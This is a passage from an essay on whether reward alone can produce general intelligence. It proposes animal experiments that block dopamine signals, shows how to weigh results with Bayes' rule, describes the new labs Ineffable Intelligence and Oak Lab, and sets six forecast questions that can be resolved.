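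None of the existing experiments lasted long enough. A good target would be ten times the usual number of trials. For the wheel task, that means about 34,000 trials, which would take around 190 days at the pace of Liebana and colleagues' mice. This is feasible, since laboratory mice commonly live for two years.

The experiment needs three groups of mice. The first has the signal blocked throughout. The second gets the same surgery and light but lacks the light-sensitive protein, so nothing is blocked. The third learns normally and has the signal blocked only afterwards. If the third group's performance collapses, the block interferes with using the skill, and the first group's failure would be weak evidence that blocking the signal prevents learning. At the end, the experimenter should also remove the block from the first group, because any mice that suddenly perform well had already learned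 the skill.

The choice of signal matters, because every view expects animals to struggle without reward prediction errors.

| Signal blocked | If the skill is only delayed | If the skill never arrives or levels off lower |
|---|---|---|
| Reward prediction error | Another signal can replace it, which would surprise every view | Little change, since every view expects it |
| Action prediction error | The strict version remains possible | Evidence against the strict version |
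| Error about neutral events | Prediction saves time but reward can do without it | Evidence against the strict version, and support for LeCun's emphasis on prediction |
| Signals for individual neurons | A broadcast signal is enough, though slow | A broadcast signal is not enough, but a scalar reward may be |

Errors about reward and errors about neutral events occur in the same parts of the brain, so suppressing dopamine all day would remove both. To remove only the errors about neutral events, the experimenter could suppress dopamine just when sound B follows sound A, before any food appears, and then test whether the rats connect A with food. That would directly test whether they need these errors to build this part of their model of the world.

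None of these results would show whether general intelligence needs human examples. The mice and rats learned without them, but people, who have the most general intelligence known, grow up among other people and constantly copy them. It would be unethical to raise a child without that help to test whether it is necessary.

Light rarely blocks a signal completely, so a delay in learning would also need checking. The experimenter should measure how much dopamine still gets through and repeat the test with weaker and stronger blocks. If mice that keep half the signal take twice as long to learn, and mice that keep a tenth take ten times as long, learning the skill probably still depends on the signal, and a complete block would prevent it. If learning time stops increasing as the block gets stronger, the mice can learn the skill through something else in the brain.

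## Weighing the results and writing forecasts that can resolve

No single experiment will settle whether reward is enough, but readers can use Bayes' rule to decide how much each result should change their confidence in the claim. The rule compares how likely the result would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

### How far one result should move a reader

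Suppose a reader starts at even odds on the learning claim, in its broad version. The result they are waiting for is an agent that learns without human data and, by the end of 2029, matches ordinary people in worlds it has never seen. They give this result a probability of 0.30 if the claim holds and 0.05 if it fails. If the result arrives, their new belief in the claim should be

(0.5 × 0.30) / (0.5 × 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.86

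If the deadline passes without it, the probabilities to use are 0.70 and 0.95:

(0.5 × 0.70) / (0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.42

Success would raise the reader's belief from 50% to 86%, while its absence would lower it only to 42%, because the reader thought success by 2029 was unlikely whether or not the claim is true. A sceptic who starts at 10% and accepts the same two probabilities would rise to 40% or fall to 8%, so people can agree about the strength of a result and still disagree about the claim.

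The reader's possible beliefs after the result, weighted by their probabilities, should average to the starting belief of 50%, so anyone who expects to become more confident whatever happens has made a mistake. This also gives a simple check on the arithmetic. The reader expects success with probability 0.175, the average of 0.30 and 0.05, so the weighted average is 0.175 × 86% + 0.825 × 42%, or about 50%.

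### Choosing the probabilities

Breaking each probability into steps makes it easier to estimate. If the claim holds, there might be an 80% chance that someone with enough computing power tries the experiment, a 50% chance that they have a good enough learning algorithm in time, and a 75% chance that they then pass the test and publish. Multiplying these gives a 30% chance of a published pass. People easily forget the second step, but without a good enough algorithm, every attempt before 2030 could fail even if the claim is true.

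Even if the claim is false, the result could still appear for other reasons. The reader might allow 2% for unnoticed human data, 2% for test worlds that were too similar to the training worlds, and 1% for luck, for a total probability of 0.05. This estimate needs more care than the probability of the result if the claim is true, because raising it from 0.05 to 0.15 lowers the belief after a success from 86% to 67%, while raising the other from 0.30 to 0.40 increases that belief only to 89%.

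Both numbers should be written down before the result is known, and the second should come from someone who thinks the claim is false. If that person would have expected the success anyway, the experiment is a poor test of their view.

### When two successes count as one

Two independent results, each six times as likely if the claim holds as if it fails, would multiply the odds by 36 and raise a 50% belief to 97%. But suppose the second success comes from the same laboratory, with the same code and simulator. If the claim fails, whatever flaw produced the first success would probably produce the second too. Given the first success, the second might have a probability of 0.9 if the claim holds and 0.8 if it fails, which would raise belief only from 86% to 87%.

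Two results support a claim less strongly if one mistake could have produced both. AlphaZero, MuZero, Dreamer and AdA all came from DeepMind, and the first two share a search method. The same applies to failures. The various poor results for SDPO, the self-distillation method, are closer to one piece of evidence about rich feedback in general than to several.

### Ineffable Intelligence

Two new companies are betting on learning from experience. The larger is David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence, based in London. Fortune (2026) reports that it was formed in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion, Europe's largest first funding round, at a valuation of about $5.1 billion. The British government's investment fund, Sovereign AI, also bought a stake, and it offers the companies it invests in access to the country's largest AI supercomputers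 (Sovereign AI, 2026). In June, Ineffable chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, according to *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026).

In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, Sonya Huang and Alfred Lin, whose firm Sequoia Capital co-led the funding round, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." They hope the system will rediscover language, science and mathematics from its own experience. As described, Ineffable's project would fit the broad version better than anything else at its scale. But Huang and Lin also write that the agent will learn "in a world built to teach it". If the staff who build that world reward intermediate steps that they choose, or decide the order of tasks, the results will support neither version.

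The company's results are also less independent of earlier ones because of who works there. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* that four of the six new "cofounders" came from DeepMind. One of them, Junhyuk Oh, led the work on DiscoRL, a machine-discovered learning rule, and will run reinforcement learning at Ineffable.

As of early December 2026, Ineffable appears to have published no papers, demonstrations or benchmark scores. When Kahn reported the hires in September, the company confirmed them but declined to say more.

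### Oak Lab

Richard Sutton and Khurram Javed announced Oak Lab in July 2026, after leaving the AI company Keen Technologies. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* reports that their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly the power a human brain uses. In the Sequoia Capital interview, Javed says this is impossible with current technology but may be possible in five to ten years.

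Unlike Ineffable, Oak Lab has published some research. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack* describes the lab's first post, on separating useful signals from noise. The standard training method, stochastic gradient descent, adjusts all of a network's parameters after each error, including those that respond only to noise. Sutton's older algorithm, IDBD, learns a separate step size for each parameter. Roughly, it takes larger steps where recent corrections agree and smaller ones where they cancel out. Sutton and Javed extended this to neural networks, and in their tests the new version learned the real pattern while the standard method was overwhelmed by noise. This result is about efficient learning and is compatible with every view of reward.

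Sutton's larger design is more relevant. In the abstract of a talk, NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, he describes an agent that repeats five steps:

1. It constructs a new feature of its world.
2. It sets itself a subtask based on that feature.
3. It learns a way of behaving that solves the subtask.
4. It learns a model of what that behaviour leads to.
5. It plans with the model.

Such an agent would fit the broad version but not the strict one. Yet Oak Lab has not ruled out human data. Javed told Sequoia Capital, "We can do as much pre-training as we want", but objected that today's models stop learning afterwards. If Oak Lab succeeded with a pretrained model, that would show the value of continual learning but provide little evidence about whether reward is enough without human examples.

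Javed also expects results to get worse before they get better, because the approach is so different. That is reasonable, but it could excuse poor results indefinitely. Sutton hopes to have much better continual learning "in the next couple years", so a forecaster could set the end of 2028 as the deadline for Oak Lab to demonstrate it.

### What silence would show

FutureSearch's *How Long Will David Silver's Ineffable Intelligence Stay Dark?*, a forecast from mid-2026, puts the median date for Ineffable's first public result at February 2028, with an 80% interval from February 2027 to June 2030. It gives three reasons: the company's computing cluster started only in June 2026, new training environments take one or two years to mature, and Silver prefers one dramatic reveal to a series of small updates.

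FutureSearch gives a 33% chance that the first headline result will be in games or simulated environments, 18% for mathematics, 10% for software agents and 5% for robotics. It gives a 23% chance of no result by the end of 2028. Games lead partly because early staff worked on Atari and XLand. Software agents rank low because Silver has said that language, video and code are already "in good hands".

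These are educated guesses about a secretive company, and the two main questions may not resolve together. FutureSearch points out that the company could at any time publish a technical note to attract recruits, which would count as a public result but hardly as a headline result.

Another superhuman game player is the most likely headline result, but it would be among the least informative. DeepMind's agents have already mastered many games without human examples, so the probability of another such result might be 0.6 if the learning claim is true and 0.5 if it is false. Seeing that result would raise a 50% belief in the claim to only about 55%. A system that proved important new theorems starting from Lean's basic rules, without any human proofs, would be far stronger evidence.

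Ineffable's silence so far is almost no evidence against the learning claim. FutureSearch's figures gave at least a 90% chance that Ineffable would publish nothing before February 2027. If silence until then had a probability of 92% when the learning claim is true and 94% when it is false, it would lower a 50% credence in the claim by about half a percentage point. Silence until the end of 2028 would be slightly stronger evidence. With probabilities of 20% and 26%, which average to FutureSearch's 23%, it would lower a 50% credence to 43%.

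The effect is small because Ineffable could be silent for many reasons. It may be keeping a success secret, waiting for a better result, or struggling with its simulators. If Ineffable began to pretrain on human data, that would be stronger evidence, since it would suggest that its staff had found learning without such data too slow or too limited. But the real reason might be pressure to earn money.

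### Six questions that can resolve

A forecast question must specify the system, the inputs it may use, the score it must reach, the deadline and the source used to determine the answer. In each question below, the deadline is the last day of the year, and the experimenters must publish a full input list. If nobody runs a suitable test in time, question 1 resolves as no and the other five are void.

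1. **Unseen worlds, 2029.** Will a single agent match the median human score in at least 16 of 20 simulated worlds it did not meet in training? It must start from random parameters. It may learn from the rewards in its training worlds, its own predictions and a general bonus for novelty, but not from human data. An independent group builds the 20 worlds after training ends, gives the agent and the human players two hours in each, and publishes the scores that settle the question.
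2. **Language from scratch, 2030.** Will agents that have never received human language correctly carry out at least 90% of one another's requests about absent objects or future plans? The inputs are the same as in question 1. The requests must be new combinations, and success must fall to chance when the experimenters scramble the messages. A paper settles the question once a second laboratory has repeated the result, whether it is a pass or a failure.
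3. **Reward with and without prediction, 2028.** Will a Dreamer-style agent that learns only from reward reach 95% of the average score of an otherwise identical agent that also learns to predict its observations? Both train on the same 14 varied tasks, without human data or rewards for intermediate steps. The question is void unless both scores have stayed flat over the last tenfold increase in training. A paper with public code and ten runs of each agent settles it.
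4. **Practice against worked solutions, 2027.** In the string-rewriting language, will a network that practised by itself come within two percentage points of one that first saw complete solutions? After this preparation, both receive only a pass-or-fail reward, and train until their scores stay flat over a tenfold increase. The measure is success on the first attempt at unseen problems. A paper settles the question if another group has run its code and obtained the same answer.
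5. **A blocked signal in mice, 2030.** If experimenters block action prediction errors from the first day, will mice still come within five percentage points of normal accuracy on the task with high and low tones? The mice get water for correct choices, no other training, and ten times the usual number of trials. The question is void if the same block disrupts mice that have already learned the task. A journal article settles it, provided the laboratory registered its plan in advance.
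6. **Novelty without a goal, 2029.** In a world with randomly generated recipes, will an agent rewarded only for novelty beat one rewarded for both novelty and a fixed goal? To win, it must make the goal object more often and keep gaining transferable skills for longer. Both agents start from random parameters and use equal computing power, and nobody chooses their curriculum. A paper with public code and ten runs of each agent settles the question.

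The table shows which view each answer would favour. It also shows how far the answer should move a reader who starts out giving a 50% probability to the view that a "yes" would favour. The probabilities are illustrative, and people on each side should replace them with their own before any results arrive.

| Question | Yes favours | No favours | Chance of yes if that view holds | Chance of yes if it fails | Belief after yes | Belief after no |
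|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unseen worlds | Broad version | Human examples or built-in structure, weakly | 0.30 | 0.05 | 86% | 42% |
| 2. Language from scratch | Broad version | Human examples | 0.40 | 0.10 | 80% | 40% |
| 3. Reward without prediction | Strict version | Broad version, or LeCun's emphasis on prediction | 0.70 | 0.20 | 78% | 27% |
| 4. Practice against solutions | Broad version | Human examples | 0.70 | 0.35 | 67% | 32% |
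| 5. Blocked signal in mice | Strict version | Broad version, weakly | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% | 40% |
| 6. Novelty without a goal | Open-ended search | A reward that keeps a fixed goal | 0.50 | 0.10 | 83% | 36% |

A no to question 1 is weak evidence because it may only mean that nobody ran the test. Either answer to question 5 is also weak evidence, since a mouse may rely on a signal that a machine could do without. Question 4 takes the fewest resources to answer, but the artificial language it uses is tiny.

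Questions 1, 2 and 4 all concern the broad version, and one very good new algorithm could make the answer to all three yes, so a forecaster should not multiply their ratios as if the questions were independent. None of the six questions tests vector reward, but the comparison of recovery times after priorities change could easily become a seventh.

### Faults that spoil a forecast

Selective publication can make a series of failures look like a success. Suppose a company privately runs 20 independent tests and publishes only the successes. Each test has a 30% chance of success if the learning claim is true and a 5% chance if it is false. The chance of at least one success is then over 99% if the claim is true, but still 64% if it is false. A reported success should therefore raise a 50% belief in the claim to only 61%, compared with 86% if the company had run a single test and it succeeded.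 A private company has no duty to report its failures, so the best protection is to give most weight to tests it announced beforehand and to ask how many others it ran.

Human data can also enter training by routes that are easy to overlook. A developer might train an agent from random parameters but use a language model to invent its tasks, judge which are interesting or write its rewards. That result could not support the broad version. The case is less clear if the language model only wrote the simulator's code, which someone would have to check for hints about the tasks. A question should resolve as void or no if the developer will not disclose enough to determine whether human data was involved.

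People on both sides may move a threshold once they know the score, especially when a small change would reverse the answer. Suppose an agent has an even chance of matching people in each of the 20 worlds in question 1, independently of the others. It has a 0.6% chance of passing in at least 16 worlds, but a 59% chance of passing in at least 10. A developer who lowered the threshold after a near miss would be reporting an ordinary result. Critics also move the threshold when they decide, after a success, that the worlds were never rich enough. The wording of the question should therefore be public from the start, with a named judge to settle disputes.

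Finally, commercial success is poor evidence about the science. A 1% chance of owning a company worth $500 billion is worth $5 billion, so investors could have accepted Ineffable's valuation while thinking the company would almost certainly fail. The funding does make a large test more likely, which should raise the forecast for question 1 a little. Revenue would be just as ambiguous, because it could come from a product that also uses human data.

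Investors' accounts of past results need checking too. Huang and Lin say that removing human games raised AlphaGo's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from about 3,700 to more than 5,000. But DeepMind also changed the network's design between the two versions, so we can't tell from the comparison how much of the gain came from removing the human games.
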